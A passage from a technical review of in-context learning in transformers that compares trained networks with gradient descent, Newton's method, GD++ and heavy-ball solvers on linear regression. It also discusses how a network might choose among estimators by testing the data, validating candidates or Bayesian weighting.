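Fu and colleagues measured this speed in the 12-layer, 8-head GPT-2 design that Garg and colleagues used, trained on noiseless linear functions of 20 inputs with up to 40 examples. To measure each layer's progress, they froze the network and trained a new readout for every layer, which gave 12 sets of predictions.

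They compared these predictions with those of known solvers using two measures. To measure similarity of errors, they listed each method's errors as the prompt grows and computed the cosine similarity of two methods' lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. To measure similarity of induced weights, they fitted a linear rule to each method's predictions on many new inputs, with the examples held fixed, and computed the cosine similarity of the fitted weights. These weights describe the linear rule that the method is in effect using. For each layer, they then looked for the number of solver steps that gave the closest match.

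Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer matched about three more Newton iterations. The number of matching gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The trend stopped in the last few layers because both the transformer and Newton's method had essentially reached the least-squares solution. A 24-layer model showed the same kind of accelerating convergence.

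The trend is more informative than the similarity scores. The derivation above shows that Newton's method after $k$ iterations and gradient descent after $2^k$ steps can make identical predictions, so a high score at one layer does not distinguish between them. Over the whole model, the transformer's errors had a similarity of 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with gradient descent, which is not a large difference.

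| | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

The second column is for a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads the prompt in order and keeps a fixed-size memory. Fu and colleagues trained one with 10 layers in the same way. It learned to predict from examples, but much less accurately than the transformer, with about the error of Newton's method after five iterations. A readout from its first layer was as accurate as one from its last, so its depth did not correspond to the steps of any iterative solver. It most resembled online gradient descent, which updates the weights on each new example and doesn't return to earlier ones. Like that method, it fitted recent examples better than old ones. Fu and colleagues suspect that its limited memory forces it to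 learn this way, whereas attention can access every example in every layer.

### Badly conditioned prompts

Fu and colleagues ran a harder test using inputs with a condition number of 100. Half of the directions had variance 100 and the other half had variance 1, and they drew new directions at random for each prompt. The fixed preconditioner that Ahn and colleagues analysed cannot speed up gradient descent here, because no fixed matrix can even out the curvature when the steep directions change from prompt to prompt.

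Gradient descent took about 2,000 steps to converge on these prompts. The transformer still performed about as well as 21 Newton iterations, the same number as for evenly spread inputs. The number probably stayed the same because the evenly spread inputs already included hard cases. With 20 inputs and about 20 examples, $S$ is usually badly conditioned even when the inputs are evenly spread on average.

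A 12-layer network cannot perform 2,000 ordinary gradient steps, so this test is the strongest evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, though it doesn't show what the network does instead.

### Newton's method in a transformer layer

Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with $k + 8$ layers can carry out $k$ Newton iterations exactly. Three layers prepare the starting matrix, each iteration takes one layer, and the last five turn the result into a prediction.

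No token in this construction stores the whole matrix $M$. The token for input $x_t$ holds only $x_t$ and the product $M x_t$. Attention computes the score $x_t \cdot M x_j$ for every example $j$ and adds up the vectors $M x_j$ in proportion to these scores. Because $S$ is the sum of the matrices $x_j x_j^\top$, the total is $M S M x_t$. The attention weights multiply it by $-\tfrac12$, and the layer adds it to the existing $M x_t$. The MLP then doubles the result, which gives

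$$2M x_t - M S M x_t ,$$

the next Newton iterate applied to $x_t$. The network has thus multiplied matrices using only vectors of length proportional to $d$.

The trained networks agree with this construction in width. With 20 inputs, one-head models with a hidden state of 32 or 64 numbers could match least squares, and smaller ones failed. They don't agree with it in depth. A 12-layer network built this way has room for four Newton iterations, but the trained one matched about 21. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that transformers can reach Newton's speed without describing how the trained network does it. (Unlike GPT-2, the proof also uses ReLU attention in which every position sees every other.)

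*How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang et al., 2024) compares trained transformers with faster, higher-order relatives of Newton–Schulz, which may match them more closely. Newton–Schulz squares the error matrix $I - MS$ at each iteration, while the higher-order methods use longer polynomials to raise it to the third, fourth or $n$-th power. Three Newton–Schulz iterations raise it to the eighth power, so a layer that makes as much progress as three iterations also matches one step of the eighth-order method. The higher-order methods also shorten the slow opening phase, where Newton–Schulz spends most of its iterations.

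### What similar predictions can establish

BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, matched the transformer's layers linearly, as Newton–Schulz did. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses curvature, without identifying which one. Conjugate gradient, which chooses each direction using the previous ones, converged more slowly than the transformer, and so did a version of BFGS that keeps only part of the curvature information.

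Different computations can also produce similar errors. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) describes a small transformer built to compute the closed-form solution for a line with one input. Its average squared test error was 0.000058, about the same as that of four steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.5, though the transformer seems too small to run four steps.

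The retrained readouts show what a linear map can extract from a layer, but later layers may not use that quantity. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) raises the broader concern that conclusions about learned solvers in simplified models may not carry over to standard transformers trained end to end.

### Shallow and deep models

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* compared separately trained transformers of different depths on noiseless problems with eight inputs, focusing on prompts with too few examples to determine the weights. The predictions of one-layer models were closest to those of a single gradient step, although the match was still poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

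The middle-sized models may have been solving the least-squares problem without enough layers to finish. Gradient descent that stops early can look like ridge regression, and so can a faster solver that runs out of layers. This explanation is simpler than a change of estimator, because the data contained no noise and so gave no statistical reason to prefer ridge regression. When the prompts did contain noise, the best-matching ridge penalty grew with the noise and stayed at the Bayes value, which is evidence about the estimator but not about the solver.

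The same work also used probes, small auxiliary networks trained to recover a chosen quantity from a model's hidden states. In a model trained on problems with four inputs, the vector $X^\top y$ became recoverable at about layer 7 and the least-squares weights at about layer 12. This order is consistent with a network that gathers information from the examples before it solves for the weights. The probes did much worse at recovering $X^\top y$ from a control model whose task always used the same weights. But gradient descent, Newton's method and the closed-form solution all use $X^\top y$, so finding it in the hidden states doesn't show which method the model uses.

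Besides a transformer that runs gradient descent, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* constructs one that computes ridge regression by updating a stored matrix inverse one example at a time. For $d$ inputs, this takes a hidden state whose size is proportional to $d^2$, because a single token has to hold a whole $d \times d$ matrix. The trained models came close to ridge regression with hidden states of 16 numbers for 8 inputs and 32 for 16 inputs. A full inverse would have 64 and 256 entries, so the trained models probably don't keep one in a single token.

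### Gradient descent at Newton's speed

The choice between gradient descent and Newton's method is less clear-cut than it seems, because a small change to gradient descent gives it Newton's speed. In the one-layer construction of von Oswald and colleagues, attention changes the labels and leaves the inputs alone. They found that deeper linear-attention transformers learn a variant, which they named GD++, that changes both:

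$$x_i \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_i, \qquad y_i \leftarrow y_i - \eta\Big(\sum_j y_j x_j\Big)\cdot x_i .$$

Here each layer recomputes $S$ from its current inputs. The first update shrinks the inputs, most strongly in the directions with the highest curvature, which makes the problem better conditioned for the next layer. The second update is the usual gradient step.

A direction with curvature $s$ has curvature $s(1-\gamma s)^2$ after one layer. Suppose $\gamma$ is always one third of the inverse of the largest current curvature. A condition number of 100 then falls as follows:

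| Layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 100 | 45 | 20 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.07 | 1.003 |

At first each layer roughly halves the condition number. Once it is near 1, the remaining excess disappears very quickly, and so does the error in the predictions. Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved that with suitable weights GD++ needs on the order of

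$$\log\kappa + \log\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

layers, which is the same rate as Newton–Schulz. Unlike a fixed preconditioner, the correction comes from the inputs in the prompt, so it works even when the steep directions change from prompt to prompt.

A network can therefore take a gradient step in every layer and still converge like a second-order method. Fu and colleagues cite this result as support for their own conclusion, and it fits their measurements. But it also means that those measurements rule out only plain gradient descent, not every method that could reasonably be called gradient descent.

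### Reading the solver from the weights

In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) extracted an algorithm from the trained weights, which avoided some of the problems of comparing outputs. They trained linear-attention transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix. Linear regression is a special case in which the missing block is a single label. The matrices typically had condition numbers of around 1,000.

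After training, they removed attention heads until only one per layer remained, set small weights to zero and replaced groups of similar weights with a common value, checking that performance held up. In the simplest setting, this left only three numbers per layer. They wrote out the algorithm that these weights define, ran it beside the network and compared the hidden states layer by layer. The mean squared difference per entry never exceeded about 0.0005. This match is better evidence than similar predictions alone, because the comparison covers the intermediate steps.

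For a single missing label, the extracted rule is GD++, but Lutz and colleagues call it EAGLE and object to describing it as gradient descent. They argue that the network was never given a weight vector to optimise during training, and that the rule resembles a Newton–Schulz loop that evens out the data while it updates the prediction. They prove that it converges at the same rate as Newton's method.

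The same rule turned up under three different constraints:

- One network had unrestricted attention.
- A second had queries and keys of dimension 5, about a quarter of the usual size, and learned to compress the data with what looks like a random projection before applying the rule.
- In the third, the data lay on several simulated machines. Each machine applied the rule to its own part, and the network averaged the updates to the columns they shared.

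Lutz and colleagues trained a separate network for each constraint. Their result suggests that networks reliably learn this rule, at least when they use linear attention and have no MLPs. It doesn't show that one network adapts its solver to the prompt.

### Newton's method for classification

For least squares, the curvature matrix is constant, so Newton's method needs only one inverse. In logistic regression, the curvature matrix depends on the current weights, so each step needs a new inverse. Giannou and colleagues construct a transformer that computes these steps with two nested loops. The inner loop inverts the curvature matrix by Newton–Schulz, using two linear-attention layers per iteration, and the outer loop uses the inverse to update the weights.

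Full Newton steps can overshoot when the weights are far from the solution. The construction therefore divides each step by $1+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is large far from the minimum and shrinks near it. While $\lambda$ is at least 1/4, each step lowers the suitably scaled loss by at least 0.02. Once $\lambda$ falls below 1/4, convergence is quadratic, as in the last rows of the speed table. The argument requires a ridge penalty on the weights, which is separate from $\lambda$.

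In Giannou and colleagues' summary of the result, the number of layers grows only as $\log\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the accuracy, but the width grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$. At an accuracy of 0.1, $1/\varepsilon^8$ is already 100 million. No realistic network could work this way, and the same is true of Bai and colleagues' construction for logistic regression.

In experiments with up to 40 layers, trained transformers seemed to do better than Newton's method over the first layers. This may be because Newton's method has to work for any dataset, whereas a trained network can adjust its first layers to the kind of data it usually receives. Trained networks may therefore converge at the same rate as Newton's method while taking different steps.

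### Models that depart from their teacher

In most of the experiments above, training rewarded only accurate predictions. Other work trains a model to reproduce the steps of a known solver, which should make it most likely to learn gradient descent when that is the solver. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) trains a model on the successive weight estimates that gradient descent produces. The model adds each estimate to the prompt as a new token, uses it to compute the next one, and learns to carry out several steps of gradient descent. Two papers from 2026 describe conditions under which a model trained on the same kind of target learns a different method.

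One is by Zhang and Cao, whose softmax layer learned normalised gradient steps even though its teacher took ordinary ones. The architecture helps to explain this, because softmax weights always sum to one, so the layer can only add a rescaled average of the examples to its estimate. The normalised gradient is such an average. The ordinary gradient also depends on the size of the loss, which this average leaves out.

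Cai and Cao (2026), in *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, changed the training target instead of the architecture. (CoT stands for chain of thought.) Their model, a single linear-attention layer, first learns to imitate gradient descent. In a second stage, training rewards it for bringing every estimate in the chain close to the true weights. The model then learns to approximate the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous movement to each gradient step:

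$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\,\nabla L(w_t) + \beta_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

The extra term in the heavy-ball method speeds up movement in flat directions, where successive gradients agree. The method still uses only gradients, and it is faster than gradient descent but slower than Newton's method. Cai and Cao assume at least ten examples per input variable. At exactly ten, a large problem has a condition number of about 3.7. Gradient descent with the best fixed step then multiplies the error by about 0.57 per step, and the heavy-ball method eventually multiplies it by about 0.32. The earlier chain-of-thought work assumed many more examples per input, which pushes the condition number towards 1 and removes the difference between the two methods.

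Cai and Cao prove that, from the middle of the chain onwards, the model's estimates stay close to those of the heavy-ball method with the best possible coefficients. The proof assumes a particular starting point for training, keeps one block of weights fixed, and covers only short chains. Their length grows as the fourth root of $\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that root is about 2, ignoring constant factors.

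Standard transformer layers have no dedicated memory of earlier gradients. *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers* (Dutta and Sra, 2024) adds such a memory by letting each layer reuse the attention outputs of previous layers. The resulting model, called a Memformer, can represent the heavy-ball method, conjugate gradient and any other method that adds up past gradients with suitable coefficients. On problems with 5 inputs and 20 examples, trained four-layer Memformers were competitive with conjugate gradient and sometimes better.

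Conjugate gradient computes new coefficients for each problem, whereas a trained Memformer uses the same coefficients for every prompt. For this reason, Dutta and Sra call the learned method only "CGD-like" (CGD is their abbreviation for conjugate gradient descent). The Memformer does well because its coefficients suit the average problem in its training data.

### Does one model switch solvers?

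No published experiment appears to show one trained transformer running gradient descent on one prompt and Newton's method on another. This section mostly compares separately trained networks that differ in depth, data, architecture or training target. These comparisons show that training can lead to different solvers, but not that a single network chooses between them.

The closest result comes from Vladymyrov and colleagues, who trained linear-attention transformers on prompts with different noise levels. They analysed a simplified pair of layers and found that it takes a gradient step whose effective size is proportional to

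$$1 - c\sum_i r_i^2 ,$$

where $r_i$ is what the least-squares fit leaves unexplained in example $i$, and $c$ is a positive number set by training. If $c$ is 0.01, the step is 10% smaller when the squared residuals add up to 10, and half as large when they add up to 50. The solver's step size thus depends on the prompt, but the update rule stays the same. With only a few layers, smaller steps also leave the weights closer to zero, as a larger ridge penalty would. The adjustment is useful because it changes the answer, so it belongs with the choice of an estimator.

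Dutta and Sra also describe a Memformer with several specialised attention heads. It adapts to unfamiliar kinds of data at test time by updating some of its parameters, so this is not in-context selection either.

A transformer may benefit little from switching solvers. It passes every prompt through the same number of layers, so using a simpler solver on easy prompts saves no computation. On noiseless least squares, $k$ Newton iterations also get at least as close to the solution as $k$ gradient steps from a comparable start. If one layer can carry out a step of either method, it is not obvious why a trained transformer would use both.

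A direct test would be to train one network on a mixture of well-conditioned and badly conditioned prompts and measure the progress per layer for each group. To show that the network switches solvers, its hidden states would also have to contain the intermediate results of one solver on the well-conditioned prompts and those of another on the badly conditioned ones. Faster convergence on the well-conditioned prompts would not be enough, because all the solvers discussed here converge faster on such problems.

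## Choosing by testing the data or by validating candidates

A transformer can run several estimators side by side on one prompt, but it has to turn their answers into a single prediction. Bai and colleagues construct two mechanisms for this. In pre-ICL testing (ICL is short for in-context learning), the network uses a summary of the examples to decide which algorithm's answer to output. In post-ICL validation, it fits every candidate on some of the examples and scores them on the rest. Trained networks may work differently. For example, those trained by Vladymyrov and colleagues handle different noise levels by making graded adjustments to a single algorithm.

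### Testing the labels first

Bai and colleagues illustrate testing with a choice between logistic regression and least squares. If every label is 0 or 1, the prompt is a classification problem, and if the labels vary continuously, it is a regression problem. The network checks each label with a function $\psi(y)$ that equals 1 at exactly 0 and 1 and falls in a straight line to zero at a distance $\varepsilon$ from either value. The summary statistic is the average

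$$\Psi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\psi(y_i).$$

A single attention layer with six heads computes $\Psi$ exactly. The graph of $\psi$ has two triangular peaks, and three ReLU functions are enough to draw each one. The peak at 0 is

$$\sigma\Big(\frac{y+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\Big) - 2\,\sigma\Big(\frac{y}{\varepsilon}\Big) + \sigma\Big(\frac{y-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The first term makes the graph rise from $-\varepsilon$, the second makes it fall after 0, and the third flattens it after $\varepsilon$. Each head computes one of the six functions, and attention's sum over the examples gives the average.

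Take $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The labels 0, 1, 1, 0 give $\Psi = 1$. With the labels 0.3, 1.7, −0.4 and 1.02, only the last is close enough to count, with $\psi(1.02) = 0.6$, so $\Psi = 0.15$. A second attention layer, with two heads, turns $\Psi$ into a switch $s$, which is 0 for $\Psi$ up to one half and then rises in a straight line to 1 at $\Psi = 1$. The final layer outputs

$$s\,\hat y_{\text{logistic}} + (1-s)\,\hat y_{\text{least squares}} .$$

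The first prompt therefore gets the prediction of logistic regression and the second that of least squares.

Testing first saves no computation here. The network runs both algorithms on every prompt, and the test only determines which result reaches the output. The network needs as many layers as the slower algorithm, plus three for the test and the switch. It also needs the very large number of heads that Bai and colleagues' version of logistic regression uses, even on prompts where the switch discards its result.

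On a classification prompt, the switch is always fully on. On a regression prompt, it can go wrong only if at least half of the labels fall close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues choose $\varepsilon$ small enough that each label has at most a 25% chance of doing so. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, then limits the chance of a mistake to $e^{-N/8}$, or 0.7% with 40 examples. The risk is usually smaller. For example, with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, only about 6% of labels from a standard normal distribution fall close enough.

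The test works only for the label values its formula covers. If a classification prompt codes its classes as −1 and 1, only about half of the labels count, so the switch stays near zero and the network applies least squares. If one of 20 binary labels is a stray 0.5, then $\Psi = 0.95$ and $s = 0.9$, so the output includes the least-squares prediction with a weight of 0.1.

Bai and colleagues give another test, which examines how the inputs and labels are related. Three layers with at most two heads each compute the average of $y_i x_i$, then the squared length of that vector, and then a switch that turns on when the length is large enough. A long vector indicates a strong linear signal. The network outputs the least-squares prediction if the signal is strong and abstains if it is weak, which Bai and colleagues call "confident linear regression". The test is reliable only when the examples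 greatly outnumber the input dimensions, because otherwise noise alone can produce a long vector.

In both constructions, a person picked the statistic in advance. *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives transformers the harder task of deciding between two hypotheses when the best statistic for doing so is linear in some episodes and quadratic in others. To do well, a network has to infer from the examples which statistic to use.

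### Validating the candidates afterwards

Validation does not require a statistic designed for the particular choice between algorithms. A marker on the prompt's examples divides them into a training part and a validation part. The network runs $K$ base algorithms on the training part to get predictors $f_1, \dots, f_K$, then computes each predictor's average error on the validation part, called the validation loss $\hat L_{\text{val}}(f_k)$.

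Three further layers turn the losses into a prediction. Attention first computes the $K$ losses, which takes two heads per candidate for squared error. The first MLP then adds up how far each candidate falls behind every candidate that beats it:

$$c_k = \sum_{l \neq k}\sigma\big(\hat L_{\text{val}}(f_k) - \hat L_{\text{val}}(f_l)\big).$$

The best candidate has $c_k = 0$. The second MLP converts $c_k$ into a score $u_k = \sigma(1 - c_k/\gamma)$, which is 1 for the best candidate and 0 for any candidate with $c_k \ge \gamma$, so $\gamma$ is a tolerance for near-ties. Attention in the last layer then blends the predictions. It goes through the list in order and gives each candidate the weight $u_k$, or whatever is left of a total weight of 1 if that is smaller.

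Suppose three candidates have validation losses of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.13, and $\gamma = 0.02$.

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| $c_k$ | 0.35 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Score $u_k$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Weight in the order shown | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight if candidate 3 comes before candidate 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only candidates 2 and 3 are within 0.02 of the best loss, so the output must be a blend of these two. Their weights depend on the order in which the network lists them. In the order shown, candidate 2 takes all the weight before candidate 3 gets any, whereas in the reverse order they share it equally. The guarantee below covers both cases because it only requires every candidate with a positive weight to have a loss close to the best.

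The tolerance is needed because a network of this kind computes a continuous function, so it must blend two candidates when their losses cross instead of jumping from one to the other. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the transition sharper but requires weights of size $1/\gamma$.

### What the guarantee promises

Let $L(f)$ be the true expected error of a predictor on new data, and suppose that $L$ is convex, as it is for squared error. The blended predictor $\hat f$ then satisfies

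$$L(\hat f) \;\le\; \min_k L(f_k) \;+\; 2\max_k\big|\hat L_{\text{val}}(f_k) - L(f_k)\big| \;+\; \gamma .$$

The first term is the true error of the best candidate, which the network cannot observe. If none of the candidates suits the data, this term is large and validation cannot reduce it. The second term is the error added by scoring the candidates on a limited number of examples. It depends on the largest gap between a candidate's validation loss and its true error, so it shrinks as the validation part grows. The third term is the tolerance. Convexity matters because it ensures that a blend's error is never higher than the weighted average of its members' errors.

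Bai and colleagues state this bound without the factor of 2, but scoring errors can both make the best candidate look worse and make a poor one look better. For example, a candidate with a true error of 0.10 might score 0.20, while one with a true error of 0.30 scores 0.19. Selecting the second candidate adds 0.20 to the error, although neither score is off by more than 0.11. The factor doesn't change how fast the bound shrinks with more examples.

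### Ridge regression with several penalties

Bai and colleagues apply validation to ridge regression with $K$ fixed penalties. The network fits all $K$ versions on the training part and scores them by squared error without the penalty. Selection adds three layers to the depth that ridge regression needs. All the candidates run for the same number of layers, so the smallest penalty, which gives the highest condition number, determines the depth.

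This network can handle a mixture of noise levels. Suppose that each prompt has one of $K$ noise levels $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_K$ and doesn't state which. The network's candidates are the $K$ penalties $d\sigma_k^2/N$, each of which gives the Bayes predictor for one noise level. For large enough $N$ and $d$, Bai and colleagues prove that its expected error exceeds that of the Bayes predictor for the whole mixture by at most a term of order

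$$\Big(\frac{\log K}{N}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

Their proof also shows that the network comes equally close to the best possible error at each noise level, not just on average.

The cube root comes from a compromise over how many examples to hold out. Holding out $N_{\text{val}}$ examples leaves fewer for fitting, which adds an error of order $N_{\text{val}}/N$. Scoring $K$ candidates on $N_{\text{val}}$ examples adds a further error of order $\sqrt{\log K / N_{\text{val}}}$. Holding out more examples raises the first error and lowers the second, and the two are equal when

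$$N_{\text{val}} = N^{2/3}(\log K)^{1/3}.$$

Both errors are then of order $(\log K/N)^{1/3}$, so reducing them tenfold takes a thousand times as many examples. The number of candidates has much less effect.

The table shows the resources needed for a prompt with 1,000 examples. The numbers of heads and MLP units are the most that the construction needs in any layer, and the last two columns ignore constant factors.

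| Penalties $K$ | Heads | MLP units | Examples held out | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 88 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 31 | 111 | 132 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 151 | 2,551 | 158 | 0.16 |

The model that Garg and colleagues trained has eight heads, which would be enough for two penalties but not three. Each token also needs space for all $K$ weight vectors, so the hidden state grows in proportion to $Kd$. The depth grows with $\log N$ and with $1/\sigma_{\min}^2$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smaller of 1 and the lowest noise level. This is because low noise requires a small penalty, which does little to improve the condition number. Reducing the lowest noise level from 1 to 0.1 therefore requires about a hundred times the depth.

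The construction outputs predictors fitted on the training part alone, whereas a statistician would usually refit the winning method on all the data. Leaving the held-out examples out of the fit matters most when $N$ and $d$ are of similar size, because each example then noticeably affects the fit. When there are many more examples than inputs, a half-and-half split loses little accuracy. Bai and colleagues use such a split to select among $K$ link functions (the curves that turn a linear score into a prediction), with an excess error of order $d/N + \sqrt{\log K/N}$.

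The exact Bayes predictor for mixed noise is also a blend of $K$ ridge regressions, but it fits each one to all the examples and weights it by the probability of its noise level. Those weights involve the determinant of a $d \times d$ matrix for each noise level, which a transformer would have to approximate. Validation avoids this calculation, and its error is still close to the Bayes predictor's when $N$ is large.

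### One algorithm that adapts to the noise

Vladymyrov and colleagues studied the same problem by first training networks on prompts with different noise levels and then working out what the networks had learned. Their transformers had one to seven layers, each with a single linear attention head and no MLP. Each prompt contained 20 examples with 10 inputs each. All examples in a prompt had the same noise level, which was drawn either uniformly between zero and some maximum or from a few fixed values.

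Such a network cannot implement Bai and colleagues' validation mechanism. Each token holds only 11 numbers, 10 for the inputs and one for the label, so it cannot store several weight vectors at once. The tokens have no markers or position information, and attention treats all the examples alike, so the network cannot set aside a particular group for validation. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that every layer of a linear transformer maintains the weight vector of a single linear regression problem, however complicated the rule for updating it.

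The network has to adapt that one weight vector to the noise. With $n$ examples and evenly spread inputs, ridge regression approximately multiplies the least-squares weights by

$$\frac{n}{n+\sigma^2}.$$

For 20 examples this factor is 0.95 at a noise level of 1, 0.69 at 3 and 0.44 at 5. A layer can produce a similar effect by shrinking the label entries according to their own size:

$$y_i \leftarrow \Big(1 - b\sum_j y_j^2\Big)\,y_i ,$$

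where $b$ is a positive number fixed by training. Noisier prompts have larger labels and so shrink more. The other adjustment is the one described in the previous section, which shortens the gradient step when the least-squares fit leaves large residuals. Both vary smoothly with the data, and neither involves a list of candidates.

Vladymyrov and colleagues compared seven-layer networks with several versions of ridge regression. The table gives excess error over an oracle, which here is ridge regression given the true noise level. The network results are the best of five training runs, because some runs were unstable.

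| | Noise from 0 to 3 | Noise from 0 to 7 | Noise 1 or 3 | Noise 1, 3 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear transformer | 0.025 | 0.057 | 0.010 | 0.035 |
| Linear transformer, diagonal weights | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.018 | 0.046 |
| GD++ | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Ridge, one fixed penalty | 0.161 | 0.530 | 0.222 | 0.422 |
| Ridge, estimated noise | 0.034 | 0.092 | 0.051 | 0.084 |
| Ridge, estimated noise with tuning | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.021 | 0.054 |

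The networks in the GD++ row serve as a control. They are diagonal linear transformers without the two noise adjustments. They do no better than ridge regression with one fixed penalty, so the ability to handle mixed noise comes from those adjustments.

Ridge regression with estimated noise tests the data before choosing a penalty. It fits least squares, estimates the noise variance from the residuals and sets the penalty to match. With 20 examples and 10 inputs, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 45% of the true variance, so the penalty is often far from the right value. The tuned version multiplies the estimate by a constant and caps it, with both the constant and the cap chosen to suit the mixture. The trained networks match or beat this tuned version in three of the four columns without inverting a matrix. When Vladymyrov and colleagues replaced the matrix inverse in the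 untuned version with gradient descent, it took about 100 iterations to converge.

In the experiments, only networks with three or more layers adapted across the range of noise levels. Two-layer networks behaved as if every prompt had the same medium noise level. A theorem in the same work shows that two layers are enough for two noise levels, but it assumes an unlimited number of examples, while the experiments used 20.

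### Why accuracy on every family leaves the mechanism open

The two-layer theorem also lets us compare the three mechanisms on a small problem. In its setting, the ideal prediction is the least-squares prediction multiplied by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The constructed network instead multiplies it by $a(1 - b\sigma^2)$, where $a$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. Two noise levels give two equations in $a$ and $b$, so the network can match the ideal factor exactly at both. For noise levels of 1 and 3, the solution is $a = 0.55$ and $b = 1/11$.

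Two other networks could choose between the factors 0.50 and 0.10 for the same two noise levels. One would estimate the noise variance and apply the factor for whichever trained variance is closer. The other would validate both factors and, in the ideal case, always find the one with the lower true error.

| Noise level | Ideal factor | Testing | Validating | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in training) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
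| 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 3 (in training) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

All three networks make the same predictions on the two families from training, so accuracy there cannot distinguish them. At a noise level of 2, they disagree completely. At a noise level of 4, the adapting network gets the sign wrong because it extends a straight line beyond the points that training fixed.

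Trained networks show the same ambiguity. With uniformly distributed noise, Vladymyrov and colleagues' full and diagonal networks had nearly equal errors at every noise level, but their predictions changed differently across layers. The diagonal network dealt with high noise in its early layers and improved on low noise later, whereas the full network improved on low noise first. When trained on noise levels of 1 and 3, the full network was more accurate at those two levels, while the diagonal network was more accurate at levels absent from training.

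The same caution applies to choices between different kinds of estimator. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) trained one transformer on a mixture of dense and sparse linear functions. The model's accuracy was close to that of least squares on dense prompts and close to that of Lasso on sparse ones. Models trained on only one of the families had much higher errors on the other. The mixed model must therefore use the examples to adapt to the family, but it could do so by testing for sparsity, by comparing two fits, or by using one procedure that shrinks small weights by an amount that depends on the data. Bai and colleagues' experiments with trained transformers also measure accuracy on each family, so they support learned selection in general more than either of the constructed mechanisms.

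Theory also leaves open whether a trained transformer chooses by validating candidates. Bai and colleagues prove that a transformer trained on enough mixed-noise prompts will approach the Bayes predictor if training finds the weights with the lowest loss. The number of training prompts needed grows with $K^3d^2$, so going from 2 penalties to 10 takes 125 times as many. The proof uses the validation network only to show that a low error is possible, so a trained network that reaches the same error in a different way also satisfies the theorem.

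Prompts with unfamiliar noise levels can rule out some mechanisms, as the table of factors illustrates, and so can reordering the examples. A network that always validates on the last quarter of the prompt would use those examples only to choose among its candidates, so moving one of them into the training part would change the fit. A test based on an average over all the examples would give the same result in any order. Order effects alone are weak evidence in GPT-style models, though, because order can also affect the prediction simply because each position receives information only from the examples before it. For such models, researchers also need to probe the hidden states and intervene on them.

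## Choosing by Bayesian weighting, and how pretraining shapes the choice

The ideal for a network trained only to predict accurately is the Bayes predictor for its pretraining mixture, whatever mechanism the network uses. This predictor averages the best predictions for all the task families, giving more weight to families that explain the prompt better, with no separate selection step. How close a trained network comes to it depends on the number of training tasks, training length and network size.

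### Why low prediction error favours a weighted average

If a prompt leaves two labels, 3 and 4, equally likely for the query, predicting 3 gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting 3.5 gives 0.25. In general, predicting the average of the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities, gives the lowest expected squared error. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) applies this fact to training on prompts. The training loss adds up the errors at every prompt length, and a sufficiently flexible network can fit each length separately, so the loss is lowest when the network predicts this weighted average at every length.

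With $K$ task families, the average splits into one term per family:

$$\hat y(D) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k \mid D)\,\hat y_k(D), \qquad p(k \mid D) = \frac{\pi_k\, p(D \mid k)}{\sum_{l}\pi_l\, p(D \mid l)} .$$

Here $D$ is the whole prompt, including the query, and $\hat y_k$ is the best prediction if the task comes from family $k$. The number $\pi_k$ is the family's share of the pretraining mixture, and $p(D \mid k)$ is the probability that a random task from the family would produce this prompt. The weight $p(k \mid D)$ is the family's posterior probability, meaning its probability given the prompt.

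When one weight is close to 1, the prediction is nearly that of a single base algorithm, and the model appears to have selected it. When the weights are more even, the prediction matches none of the base algorithms. Only some of the base algorithms are standard estimators. For linear functions with Gaussian coefficients and a fixed noise level, $\hat y_k$ is ridge regression, but for sparse functions Lasso only approximates $\hat y_k$.

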